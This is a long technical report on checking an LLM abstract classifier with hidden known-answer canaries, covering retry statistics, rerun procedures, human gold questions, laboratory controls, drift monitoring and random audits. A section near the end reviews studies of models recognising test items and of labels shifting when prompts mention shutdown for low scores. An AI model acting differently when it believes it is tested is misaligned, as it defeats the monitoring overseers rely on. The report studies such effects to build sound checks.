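### The retry trap

A program that reruns a blocked batch until it passes will eventually accept almost anything. Suppose that a fault persists in every run and that the batch passes two canaries by luck 16% of the time. The chance that the program accepts it within *r* attempts is:

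```
P(accepted within r attempts) = 1 - (1 - 0.16)^r
```

With five attempts, this comes to 58%. The batches that pass late also show the danger. In the last column below, we assume that 5% of batches have a persistent fault and that a good batch fails only through false alarms, at a rate of 2% per attempt.

| Attempt | Faulty batches accepted so far | Share of batches passing on this attempt that are faulty |
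|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 29% | 27% |
| 3 | 41% | 94% |
| 5 | 58% | Over 99% |

In the example job, about 70 batches would pass on the second attempt, 19 of them faulty. About 17 would pass on the third, only one of them good. Good batches rarely fail twice, so nearly all those that reach a third attempt are faulty. If half of the faults cleared up on the second attempt, the faulty share of batches passing on that attempt would fall from 27% to 8%.

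Many faults probably lie between these extremes and appear in some runs of a batch but not others. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived a formula for this case, extending work such as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). As the number of attempts grows, the chance of ending with a correct result levels off at the chance that an accepted attempt is correct. For a batch that the model gets wrong in nine runs out of ten, the two canaries give a ceiling of about 40%. More attempts make it nearly certain that the program accepts a reply, but about 60% of the time that reply will be bad.

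An average success rate can hide such batches. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B solved a typical maths problem in 27% of attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them. The figure calculated from each problem's own success rate is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Likewise, a job in which most reruns succeed can still contain batches that no rerun will fix.

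The operator should therefore cap the attempts and record every one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that retrying a check until it passes, without recording the attempts, fills the accepted set with flukes. *SWE-Prometheus* (2026), a test of coding agents, allows retries only for technical faults such as a crashed checker, and it keeps the original record and states the reason for each retry. Its rule would forbid rerunning a batch after a canary failure, because that failure is a judgement on the labels. An operator who allows a rerun should at least store the number of attempts beside the labels, so that people can first check the batches that passed only after a retry.

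### A procedure for blocked batches

The operator should identify the kind of failure before rerunning anything. The system in *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (2026), which builds software for moving data between programs, sorts every error message. It retries a call if the checking service failed, sets aside false errors from the checker, and sends only real errors for repair. It stops after five repair cycles, or earlier if the errors stop decreasing. These repairs use the error message, but a failed canary gives the model nothing to correct, so a canary check needs a lower cap on reruns.

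In the worked example, the canaries block about 6% of batches. If they block five of the first 20, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, the operator should stop the job and look for a fault in the prompt or the canaries.

For a single blocked batch, the operator can take these steps, stopping as soon as the labels pass:

1. Run all 20 abstracts again in a new random order, with four fresh canaries, two of each class.
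2. Split the batch into two batches of ten, each with four fresh canaries.
3. For any half that fails, change the prompt or the model.
4. Send whatever still fails to a person.

The first step removes faults caused by the order or by a bad canary. Using four canaries instead of two lowers a persistent fault's chance of passing from 16% to 2.6%, while a good batch still passes 96% of the time. Over the three automatic steps, about 7% of the labels from persistently faulty batches would get through, compared with 41% with two canaries per step. These figures assume that canaries in the same reply fail independently, so the real improvement will probably be smaller.

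Splitting a failed batch helps if the batch was too large or if one abstract disrupts the reply. If one half passes and the other fails, the cause may be in the failing half, and further splits can narrow it down. In a study by Figalová and colleagues, GPT-5.4 found 82.6% of the eligible papers when it received papers in files of about 100, but only 66.8% when it received all 1,131 at once. This provides some support for smaller batches, though the study didn't isolate batch size from other differences between the workflows.

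Where possible, the operator should change one thing at a time, so that the log shows which change fixed the batch. Parekh and colleagues recommend the same approach for repeating their failed audit, keeping the batch size fixed and changing only how the papers are supplied.

A new prompt or model is most useful when the same fault recurs after the items are reordered and the batch is made smaller. Zhang and Martinez concluded that when a model barely distinguishes the two classes, neither more ratings nor more human labels will help classify individual items, and the model has to improve. The operator should test any new prompt or model on the canaries before using it.

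Changing the model works less well against item errors, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistently wrong answers, compared with 45 expected by chance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different type of automated judge.

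The last step need not take much human time. If half of the 117 real failures in the worked example remain after all the automatic steps, a person reviews about 1,170 abstracts, or 2% of the job. The lead reviewer in the gaze study took 1.04 minutes per record, so this would take about 20 hours.

### Why all the labels should be replaced

When a rerun passes, its labels should replace all 20 labels from the blocked run, because the pass is evidence only about the new reply. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) applied a similar standard to faults that researchers had planted in batches of 200 files. The system got credit for a faulty batch only if it held back every affected file or reran the whole faulty step.

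In the gaze study, keeping every "yes" from either run would have raised the number of eligible papers found from 261 to 276 and the number kept for full reading from 493 to 548. But both runs covered the whole collection, so every abstract had two chances of a "yes". If the operator applies this rule only to blocked batches, only the abstracts in those batches get a second chance. The rule also brings back false positives from a run that the canaries had rejected.

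### Why some passed batches should be rerun

A blocked batch that passes on the second attempt may have been sound from the start. To find out whether the blocks identify bad batches, the operator also needs to rerun batches that passed and compare the results. Hegde made this comparison on 400 maths questions. Retrying the flagged answers raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, while retrying the same number of randomly chosen answers lowered it by 2.7 points.

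In the example job, the operator could pick 170 passed batches at random, to match the 170 blocked ones, and rerun them in a new order with four fresh canaries. This adds about 6% to the number of batches. The operator keeps the first labels of these batches in the results, since the rerun is only a measurement.

If all faults persist, the canaries should block about 68% of the previously blocked batches again, but only 5% of those that passed. If every rerun behaves like a fresh batch, both rates should be about 9%. Rates near 9% would mean that the first block didn't predict the second, either because the faults were brief or the canaries were failing at random.

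To separate those two explanations, the operator can compare how many real labels change in each group. Brief faults should produce many more changes in the blocked batches, whereas random canary failures should produce about the same number in both groups. The operator should count changes from "no" to "yes" separately, because a batch in which the model answered "no" to everything may have had only one or two wrong labels. A person who doesn't know which run produced which label should then judge a sample of the changed abstracts, since a change doesn't show which label was right.

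## Records from human annotation and laboratories: known-answer checks before language models

Researchers who pay people to label data have long hidden known-answer items among the real ones, and clinical laboratories run samples with known contents alongside those of patients. Records of both practices are relevant to two ideas behind canaries: that a check has to resemble the real work, and that one wrong answer can justify holding back a whole batch. They don't show how often an LLM classifier spoils a batch.

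### Gold questions and attention checks

A gold question is an item with a known answer that a researcher mixes into an annotator's work. Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, call such items honeypots. They also describe using the trusted answers to help a statistical model estimate each annotator's reliability, so that better annotators' votes count for more.

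*Quality Control Features*, the documentation for the annotation tool Potato, describes separate settings for attention checks, which test only whether the annotator is reading, and gold items, which test accuracy. One sample attention check reads "Please select 'Positive' for this item to verify you are reading carefully." A sample gold item is an ordinary complaint about terrible service, with the label "negative". In the sample settings, the tool inserts an attention check every 10 items and blocks an annotator after five failures. It inserts a gold item every 20 items and silently compares the annotator's accuracy with a 70% minimum. By default, the tool keeps the labels that a blocked annotator has already finished, whereas an operator using must-pass canaries discards the labels and continues to use the model.

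In the *Swift Linked Data Miner* experiment, the researchers discarded a worker's whole set after one wrong test answer, so the test answers had to be indisputable. For the "Yes" questions, they used statements that a logic program had derived from a formal description of the subject, which made the statements true by construction.

Gold questions lose their value when workers recognise them. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), workers can identify them collectively and then take more care over them than over other questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* notes that small pools make this easier because the questions repeat. One remedy is programmatic gold, where a program creates new gold questions by altering labelled items in known ways. An LLM classifier with no memory between prompts can't learn from earlier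 prompts which items are canaries, so reusing 20 canaries per class is less risky than reusing 20 gold questions with a crowd.

*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, cites research that found highly skewed answers to be the biggest threat to gold questions. In the example job, only 4.2% of the papers are safety papers, so someone who answered "no" to every abstract would pass three gold questions drawn at random from the papers 88% of the time. The survey also cites a study in which workers were most precise when the gold answers were evenly distributed. Both findings support using one canary of each class instead of matching the share of safety papers.

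### Passing the check and failing the task

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had people label German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants. The annotators said whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively. The researchers added attention checks that told annotators which answers to select, and used fewer of them as the study went on.

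| Phase | Comments | Attention checks per 100 items | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | 50 | About 10 | 8 |
| Pilot | 200 | About 5 | 6 |
| Main round | 4,750 | About 3 | 6 |

They excluded two people after the qualification test. One passed two of three checks, below the 80% pass mark. With only three checks, a single mistake means failing, so a careful annotator who slips on 5% of checks would fail 14% of the time. The other passed the checks but barely agreed with the other annotators on whether comments were negative (average kappa 0.13). Attention checks couldn't reveal this problem, because selecting a named answer doesn't require judging hostility.

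The six remaining annotators passed 83 to 100% of their checks over the whole study and every check in the main round. Each of them labelled about 1,100 comments in that round, including roughly 33 checks. Yet their agreement on the final label was only 0.43 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement probably reflects honest differences over what counts as hostile, so it doesn't prove that anyone worked badly, but a perfect score on the checks was clearly weak evidence of the labels' quality.

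Attention checks of this kind suit an LLM classifier even less. A sound classifier should treat an abstract as text to label and ignore any instruction inside it, so it could fail a check that a classifier that followed the instruction would pass.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* compared the two kinds of check. The researchers recruited 90 people through Prolific, an online platform, and asked them to choose the safer of two chatbot responses in each of nine tasks. Two of the tasks were checks. For half of the people, these looked like the other seven and had a clear answer, while for the other half they also contained an instruction to pick a particular response. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both checks right.

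| Kind of check | Accuracy on the other tasks after passing both | Accuracy after failing at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking checks separated good annotators from worse ones slightly more clearly. Over seven tasks, the two gaps were about 0.8 and 0.5 of a task per person, and each version had only 45 people, so the result is suggestive at best.

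People who failed a check still got more than 80% of the other tasks right, so rejecting someone's work over a single failure is harsh. Mistaken rejections also cost much more when the labels come from people. Hakimi and colleagues paid about 8.3 cents per human label and 0.1 cents per GPT-5.2 label, so discarding 20 good labels would waste about $1.66 of a person's work or 2 cents of the model's. A strict rule is therefore easier to justify for an LLM classifier.

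### Why people need more golden questions

The golden-questions paper also uses a principal-agent model to explain how annotators respond to checks. In the model, a company (the principal) pays an annotator (the agent) whose effort it can't observe. The annotator weighs the pay against the effort, and the company weighs the value of the data against the pay.

The company estimates the annotator's effort, *θ*, from the answers to *n* golden questions. It uses maximum likelihood, choosing the value of *θ* that makes those answers most probable. The annotator receives a base payment, plus a bonus if the estimate reaches a threshold.

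In one version of the model, the annotator judges a share *θ* of the items properly and guesses on the rest. For a question with two options and a certain answer, this gives:

```
P(correct)      = theta + (1 - theta)/2 = (1 + theta)/2
estimated theta = 2 x (share of golden questions correct) - 1
```

Someone who gets 18 of 20 golden questions right has an estimated *θ* of 0.8 and would earn the bonus if the threshold were 0.7.

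If effort were fixed above the threshold, the chance of wrongly withholding the bonus would fall exponentially as the company added questions. But a longer test is more predictable, so the annotator can work only slightly above the threshold and still expect to pass. The company then has to move the threshold closer to the effort it wants, which makes the result uncertain again. The researchers proved that the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), and that no payment scheme of this kind can guarantee a faster rate. At that rate, going from 10 golden questions to 100 would reduce the variance by a factor of about 4.5.

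This limit shouldn't apply to canaries as long as the language model doesn't adjust its work in response to the check. In the two-state model, the chance that a failed batch passes does fall exponentially with the number of canaries. The paper recommends a few tens to a hundred golden questions, but two or three canaries per batch may be enough.

The researchers chose golden questions using a reward model, which predicts which of two responses people will prefer. They calculated the model's certainty about each pair as 2|*p* − ½|, where *p* is the predicted probability that people prefer the first response, and took the most certain pairs. On most of the six datasets, the model's prediction matched the human label for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs.

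A similar method could suggest candidate canaries, but 90% agreement is too low for items that can block a batch. The researchers suggest that experts filter the candidates. Models that make the same errors could also introduce them into the answer key. Potato guards against this by excluding machine raters when it checks whether annotators agree on an item enough to make it a gold question.

### Hidden tests in working organisations

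Khan, in *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, describes a way to check the work of three annotators who transcribe, translate and extract facts from calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Each batch has 30 recordings, including three that doctors or other trusted staff have already annotated. The annotators don't know which three. The pass mark is 85% for transcription and 90% for the other two tasks, figures that Khan calls educated guesses. Khan preferred this check to comparing the annotators with one another, because all three could mishear a word in the same way and still agree.

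The share of known-answer items, 10%, is close to the 9% in the example job, but the team uses them differently. The scores go into a running average for each annotator. A reviewer separately accepts or returns the other 27 recordings, even if the annotator scored well on all three known-answer items.

The team saves a copy of the trusted answer when a recording enters a batch, so later corrections don't change old scores. If the scoring software is unavailable, the team records the result as ungradable, not as a failure. A canary program should likewise log which version of the label it used and keep technical faults separate from wrong labels. Khan gives no figures on how well the scheme works.

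A crime laboratory's records show that tests are hard to disguise. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes fake cases that staff in Houston submitted as police evidence from 2015 to 2018. Analysts completed 861 of these cases without being told they were tests, and recognised 51 (6%) as fake. In the seized-drugs section, they recognised 31 of 284 (11%). The clues included handwriting on some forms that was too neat for a police officer, fingerprints that were "too good", and consecutive case numbers on one set of blood samples.

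The laboratory disguised the cases because people may work differently when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that declared tests may inflate accuracy for this reason and because they don't resemble casework. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which crime laboratories made errors more often on disguised samples than on declared ones.

The laboratory judged all the completed cases satisfactory. The unexpected results came from mistakes in preparing the tests. In one case, staff had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, which made the answer key wrong, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. In another, the drug section overlooked a ticked box that asked for fingerprint processing. That case could still count as satisfactory because the standard covered only the identity of the drug.

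### Positive and negative controls

US rules for clinical laboratories, published in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, contain something close to a must-pass rule. For a test with a yes-or-no result, a laboratory normally has to run a positive and a negative control at least once each day it tests patients' samples. Staff must handle the controls the same way as the samples. The laboratory can't report patients' results until the controls meet its criteria.

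The closest documented match to must-pass canaries may be a cancer blood test that applies a must-pass rule to every batch. Audetat, Tschida and colleagues (2022) describe the test in *Analytic and Clinical Validation of a Pan-Cancer NGS Liquid Biopsy Test*. It uses fragments of DNA and RNA from a patient's blood to look for alterations in 52 genes, including small mutations, extra copies of a gene, and fusions, in which parts of two genes have joined.

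The laboratory makes a positive control that contains examples of every type of alteration, including five small mutations, three fusions and DNA from tumour cells with extra gene copies. Staff add the mixture to pooled blood plasma and process it alongside each batch of patients' samples, from the first extraction to the final analysis. A batch fails if the test misses any type of alteration in the control, just as one failed canary would block a batch.

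A separate negative control contains no genetic material, so any variant found in it points to contamination. It must show no variants and have either at most 6 million reads (sequenced fragments) or an average read length of at most 45 base pairs. Both limits are well below the minimums for a patient's sample, which needs at least 10 million reads and an average length of at least 80 base pairs. A negative canary is more like plasma from a healthy donor, because it contains a full text from outside the target class.

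The positive control is an easy case. Over seven days of testing, the laboratory set the control's acceptable range for one gene, *HER2*, at 2.14 to 3.77 times the normal number of copies, but the test can reliably detect an increase as small as 1.40 times. A modest loss of sensitivity could therefore hide faint alterations in patients' samples while the control still tested positive. To catch such a loss, the laboratory charts the control's readings and looks for values outside the range. A canary gives only a right or wrong label, so the operator has to watch its failure rate over many batches.

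The laboratory also checks each sample individually. For instance, it must find RNA from at least one of two reference genes in a sample before it accepts that sample's fusion result. An operator could add a similar check by having the model copy the first few words of each title beside its label. This would tie the label to the text more closely than an identifier does.

### How far the comparisons hold

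| | Gold question for a person | Laboratory control | Must-pass canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shares with the real items | The same annotator | Reagents, machines and staff | One prompt and one response |
| What can make it misleading | Fatigue, pay, learned answers | A fault in one patient's tube | An error on one real item |
| Usual result | A score for the person | A measured quantity | A right or wrong label |
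| Usual response to failure | Warn or exclude the person | Withhold results and investigate | Block the batch and rerun it |

Practice with human annotators supports making canaries resemble the real items and including both classes. It gives less support for rejecting a batch after one error, because a gold question usually tests someone who will keep working, and a tired or careless annotator is likely to do badly on the next set too. A model carries no memory between separate prompts, so a failed canary is weak evidence about the next batch unless the cause, such as a bad prompt, persists.

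Laboratory practice supports withholding the whole batch when a control fails, because a spoiled reagent could have affected every sample. The items in a prompt are less closely linked, since a model can label a canary correctly and misjudge the abstract beside it. But a canary can reveal that a list of labels has shifted, because the canary may get the wrong label too, whereas a laboratory control won't reveal that staff have swapped two patients' tubes.

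Several of the laboratory rules in eCFR have direct counterparts for language-model classifiers. A laboratory that uses calibration material as a control must take it from a different lot than the one used for calibration. Similarly, an operator should keep canaries out of the prompt's worked examples. A laboratory must also retest its controls after a complete change of reagents, just as an operator should rerun the canaries after changing the prompt or model.

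When a control fails, the laboratory must review every patient result since the last acceptable run. A canary check in every batch makes such a review less necessary, but in the worked example two canaries still miss 16% of failed batches. If the check blocks several batches close together after a model update, the operator should also inspect the batches that passed between them.

The rules go further when a result depends on someone's judgement of each sample. For cervical smears, a laboratory must check its stains with control materials and have a second qualified person re-examine at least 10% of the cases that the first reader called negative. Deciding whether an abstract is about AI safety takes similar judgement, so the operator needs people to review some of the real abstracts that the classifier rejected to find safety papers it missed.

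## Monitoring of running systems: drift, recognised test items and random audits

A must-pass rule uses each canary result once, to accept or block a batch. Comparing the results over time can also show whether the classifier is changing. Suppose the operator in the example finishes the 55,794 papers and then classifies new ones every month. If the share of "yes" labels falls from 4.2% to 3%, researchers may be writing fewer papers about AI safety, or the model may have become stricter. The operator can't tell which from the labels on new papers alone, but can by repeatedly classifying a fixed set of texts, because those texts stay the same while the model may change.

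### Anchor sets and e-processes

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses a similar problem for companies that use a language model, the judge, to score their product's answers. The model's provider can update it without notice, so a falling average score may mean that the product has got worse or that the judge has become stricter.

Li's method adds an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people scored before monitoring began. At regular intervals, the program picks one anchor at random and sends it to the current judge. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them move relative to the human scores, the judge has changed.

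The method first measures a baseline, the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores over the whole anchor set. It then tracks the evidence of a change with an e-process, which works like a series of bets at fair odds. The program starts with one unit and bets that the judge has changed. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence of a change. With scores from 0 to 1, the calculation is:

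```
gap       g = (judge's score - human score + 1) / 2
factor    e = 1 + bet x (baseline - g)     to detect a harsher judge
          e = 1 + bet x (g - baseline)     to detect a more lenient judge
evidence  W = e1 x e2 x ... x en
alarm     when any W reaches 2R / alpha

R = number of scales the judge scores on
alpha = highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm
```

The program sets each bet from earlier anchors only, and keeps it small enough that *W* can't become negative. By Ville's inequality, if nothing changes, the chance that *W* ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit covers the whole run, so the operator can check *W* after every anchor without raising the chance of a false alarm above it.

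For example, with one scale and an *alpha* of 10%, the alarm threshold is 20. Suppose the judge initially agrees with people on average, so the baseline is 0.5, and the bet stays at 1. If the judge starts scoring every anchor 0.2 lower, the gap falls to 0.4 and each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1.1. The alarm sounds after 32 anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, some gaps are below 0.5 and others are above it. A gap of 0.4 followed by one of 0.6 multiplies the evidence by 1.1 and then 0.9, leaving it slightly lower.

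Li tested the method on one dataset of assistants' answers and one of summaries. Each stream had 1,200 items, and the judge changed at item 300. After every fifth item, the judge rescored one of 200 anchors. The table shows how many of 60 streams had an alarm after the change, and the median delay in items.

| Change in the judge | Answers: detected | Answers: delay | Summaries: detected | Summaries: delay |
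|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version, slightly more lenient | 97% | 498 | 83% | 555 |
| Stricter scoring prompt | 97% | 370 | 100% | 205 |
| Artificial drop of 0.25 | 97% | 120 | 100% | 140 |

The method raised false alarms in 3% of streams without a change, below the 10% limit. A common alternative is to compare recent scores with the baseline at the 5% significance level whenever a new score arrives. Each comparison is another chance of a false alarm, and this approach raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged answer streams and 67% of unchanged summary streams. Page–Hinkley, an older change detector that Li tuned on unchanged streams, kept these rates to 8% and 3% respectively, but it detected the new model version in only 8% of answer streams and 40% of summary streams.

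Detecting small changes requires many anchors. A delay of 498 items corresponds to about 100 anchor scores. With only 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 items, the method detected the new version in 7% of streams.

A second e-process monitors the product's scores, but a harsher judge can also trigger its alarm. Li's rule therefore attributes the product alarm to the judge if the anchors raise an alarm first, or within a set number of items afterwards (the window). With the stricter prompt and a window of 300 items, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 streams of answers and all 120 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors, one every 20 items and a window of 50 items, it wrongly attributed an artificial change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 streams of answers. Evidence from the anchors has to accumulate quickly enough to keep up with the product monitor.

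The human labels can also go out of date. If researchers start to count more kinds of work as AI safety, a model that follows the new usage will disagree with the old labels, and people will need to relabel the anchors.

### Using pooled canary results

Unlike must-pass canaries, anchors can't reveal that a particular batch has gone wrong, because the program sends them separately from the real items. A wrong score on an anchor also doesn't block anything. Anchors don't need indisputable labels, because the baseline already includes any steady disagreement between the judge and people. Scored gold items, including hard ones, would therefore make better anchors than easy canaries.

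Canary results can still feed an e-process at no extra cost. For each batch, the operator records 1 if the canaries block it and 0 if they don't:

```
e = 1 + bet x (result - baseline)
```

In the worked example, the canaries block about 6% of batches, so the baseline is 0.06. With a bet of 1.064, each block doubles the evidence and each pass multiplies it by 0.936. If the block rate rises to 12%, the evidence will reach 20 after about 120 batches, or 2,400 abstracts. If the rate rises only to 8%, the evidence tends to shrink because that bet is too large. Even with the best bet, reaching 20 would take about 930 batches, a third of the original job. Pooled canaries can therefore reveal a large change within days or weeks, depending on the volume of work, but a small change may go unnoticed for much longer.

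The operator should count only first attempts, since reruns come from batches that have already failed. If a trial of 200 batches gives a baseline block rate of 6%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If the true rate is 8%, monitoring against the 6% baseline can eventually raise an alarm even though nothing has changed. Li avoids this problem by scoring every anchor at the start. An operator with only a short trial should set the baseline near the top of the plausible range, even though this slows detection.

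A canary also shares its prompt with real items, which change from batch to batch. Longer or more confusing abstracts could make canaries fail more often even if the model hasn't changed. To check, the operator can save some complete batches and resend them at intervals with every item in the same order. If the saved batches still pass as often as before, the new abstracts are the more likely cause.

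### Changes that an average hides

A model can change while its pass rate stays the same. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemini classify 12 maths tasks, then repeated the test seven weeks later, after an update from version 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash. It classified seven tasks correctly in each test, but not the same seven. With so few tasks, ordinary variation between runs could explain the difference. Still, an operator who logs only the overall pass rate would miss such a change, so the log should record each canary's result.

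To tell drift from ordinary variation, the operator needs to know how much the results vary when nothing changes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this variation in a test for changes in models' behaviour, such as a greater willingness to seek resources that a task doesn't require. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varied the share of harmful answers in the training data, and asked each version a fixed set of questions twice. On the 180 self-interest questions, the two sets of answers from the same version typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

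This variation limits how small a drift the test can detect. When a model gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, the test could reliably detect a drop of about 3 percentage points. For models with lower starting rates, the smallest detectable change was between 6.5 and 11 percentage points. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many independent questions.

In a preliminary run, two of seven kinds of behaviour shifted clearly, but the average over all seven didn't change. An overall average can hide shifts like these, so an operator should track canary results by class and by topic.

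Test results also depend on the model's settings. One model fine-tuned on data with 75% harmful answers scored only about 1 point lower than a version trained on correct advice when both reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. Canaries automatically run with the same settings as the rest of their batch, but an operator who tests anchors separately has to match the job's settings.

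### Whether models treat test items differently

Canaries and anchors are informative only if the model labels them as it would label real items. A model might recognise that an item is a test and label it differently as a result, but evidence of recognition doesn't establish that the labels change.

Kaplan looked for a link between how test-like a question seemed and how much the answers to it drifted. Two language models rated each question from 1 to 7 for how likely it was to come from a test, and the average rating was 6. Across 30 groups of self-interest questions, the correlation between the rating and the amount of drift was essentially zero. This is mildly reassuring, but nearly all the questions looked like tests, so Kaplan had few natural-looking ones for comparison and doesn't rule out an effect. The questions also asked about the model's own conduct, which gives it more reason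 to behave well in a test than sorting abstracts does.

Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that familiar kinds of probe can be distinguished from ordinary requests. A canary that is a real abstract, formatted like the items around it, should be harder to recognise, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activations of six open models distinguished test prompts from real users' conversations. At the best layer of each model, the AUROC was above 0.7 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts gave no sign that the model had identified the prompt as a test. Reading the replies is therefore a poor way to find out whether a model distinguishes canaries from real inputs.

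Whether a model notices a test is also a poor predictor of what it will do. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared several measures of noticing, behaviour and control in up to 37 open models, and only one of 15 correlations between them was significant. In one experiment, 35 models complied on average with 18.0% of plain harmful requests, 13.2% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. The models may have become more cautious after any such statement, whether or not they believed they were in a test.

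*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on plain labelling. In the study, three models labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, first with a neutral system prompt and then with short notices about the consequences of the scores. One notice said that models with low safety scores would be shut down.

For two of the models, the notices reduced the share of subtly harmful answers labelled unsafe by 4.0 to 7.3 percentage points on one set of requests. For the third, a reasoning model, the largest reduction was from 33.1% to 23.3%. That model ran at a temperature of 0.6 and labelled each answer once per condition, so chance may explain part of its change. The share of plain refusals labelled unsafe in the same set, all clearly safe, changed by at most 1.3 points. For openly harmful answers, the share changed by up to 5.3 points, and not always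 in the same direction. There was no mention of the consequences in any of the reasoning model's 4,560 reasoning traces.

The experiment shows that context can change a label even when the text stays the same, especially if the text is ambiguous. It doesn't show that a model recognises hidden test items, because the notice applied to every item and stated what was at stake. An operator should still leave canaries, scores and blocked batches out of the prompt, because mentioning them might change the labels on borderline abstracts without changing the label on a clear canary.

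Canaries would be misleading if a model labelled them carefully and the other abstracts carelessly. No study appears to have tested for this. As a partial check, the operator can show the model some complete batches in a separate trial and ask it to pick out one abstract that was added. With two canaries among 22 abstracts, a random guess is right 9% of the time. A much higher rate would mean that the canaries stand out and need replacing, although it wouldn't prove that the model labels them differently.

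### Random audits of the real labels

Operators choose canaries for their clarity, and this is true even of canaries that the model can't recognise. A random audit instead samples the real items that the classifier has labelled. Each of these items has a known chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample can be used to estimate the error rate across all of them, including the hard cases.

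Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026), for example, used Claude Opus to screen the titles and abstracts of 3,035 records for *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, a literature review on the heat that cities release through human activity. For each record, the model produced a recommendation to include or reject it and a confidence level of high, medium or low. It recommended including 513 records and rejecting 2,522.

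The researchers reviewed the 25 low-confidence rejections themselves and had the model screen the other 2,497 again. This time the model picked out 154 records for another look, and 25 of these turned out to be relevant papers. It rejected the remaining 2,343 a second time.

The researchers drew a random sample of 150 rejected papers to estimate how many of the rejected papers were relevant. They took 90 from the high-confidence rejections and 60 from the medium-confidence ones, sampling a larger fraction of the medium-confidence group because errors seemed more likely there.

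None of the 90 high-confidence rejections in the sample was relevant. The researchers calculated an upper 95% limit of about 4% on the miss rate and accepted the remaining high-confidence rejections without further review. That limit is fairly loose, since a 4% miss rate would mean losing 40 relevant papers for every 1,000 records in the group, which is many compared with a final collection of 577. The true rate could also be close to zero, and only a larger sample could narrow the range.

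The researchers flagged nine of the 60 medium-confidence rejections for a closer look and, after reading the full texts, found none of them relevant. They still decided that nine doubtful cases justified checking the rest of the medium-confidence group. That check produced 26 candidates, of which 12 were relevant.

It isn't surprising that the sample missed those 12 papers. For instance, if the medium-confidence group had contained 600 records, the 12 relevant papers would have been 2% of it, and a random sample of 60 would have missed all of them more than a quarter of the time. If the researchers had counted only confirmed errors, they might have stopped at the sample. An operator auditing a classifier should likewise record both doubtful labels and definite errors.

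Canaries could not have produced these estimates. By the rule of three, a perfect record on unmistakable papers about urban heat would have put an upper bound on the miss rate for such papers only. The model had twice judged the abstracts of the 12 recovered papers irrelevant, and canaries would not have shown how many such abstracts there were. A known-answer set of harder items has a similar limitation. The model agreed with the researchers on 74 of 93 records they had labelled, but they had also used those records to refine the prompt, so they treated the result as a consistency check, not an estimate of accuracy.

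Audits are less efficient when the class is rare. In the example job, the classifier rejects roughly 53,500 abstracts. If it misses 10% of the safety papers, about 234 of the rejected abstracts, or 0.44%, are safety papers. A person who checks 500 random rejections will find about two. From that result, the operator can conclude only that the classifier has missed between about 60 and 780 papers. Sampling more heavily where the model reports lower confidence can help if the operator calculates a miss rate for each group and weights it by the group's size. The high-confidence group still needs a large sample, because even a very low miss rate there can add up to many papers.

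A running system needs repeated audits. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service in which a language model checks short explanations of recommendations before users see them. Each week, at least three people rate a sample of about 300 explanations. The sample contains fixed proportions of explanations that the judge passed, sent for revision or dropped, with extra weight on new titles. The team compares the judge's result with the spread among the human raters, so the acceptable range widens in weeks when people find the items hard. A worse judge could also pass the audit more easily in those weeks.

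During a large online trial, the judge stayed within range on every measure every week, so the team didn't retune it. Yet human reviewers repeatedly found kinds of failure that the agreement scores did not reveal, including gaps in the scoring rules. Canaries would probably have missed these too, because an operator can only write a canary for a rule that already exists.

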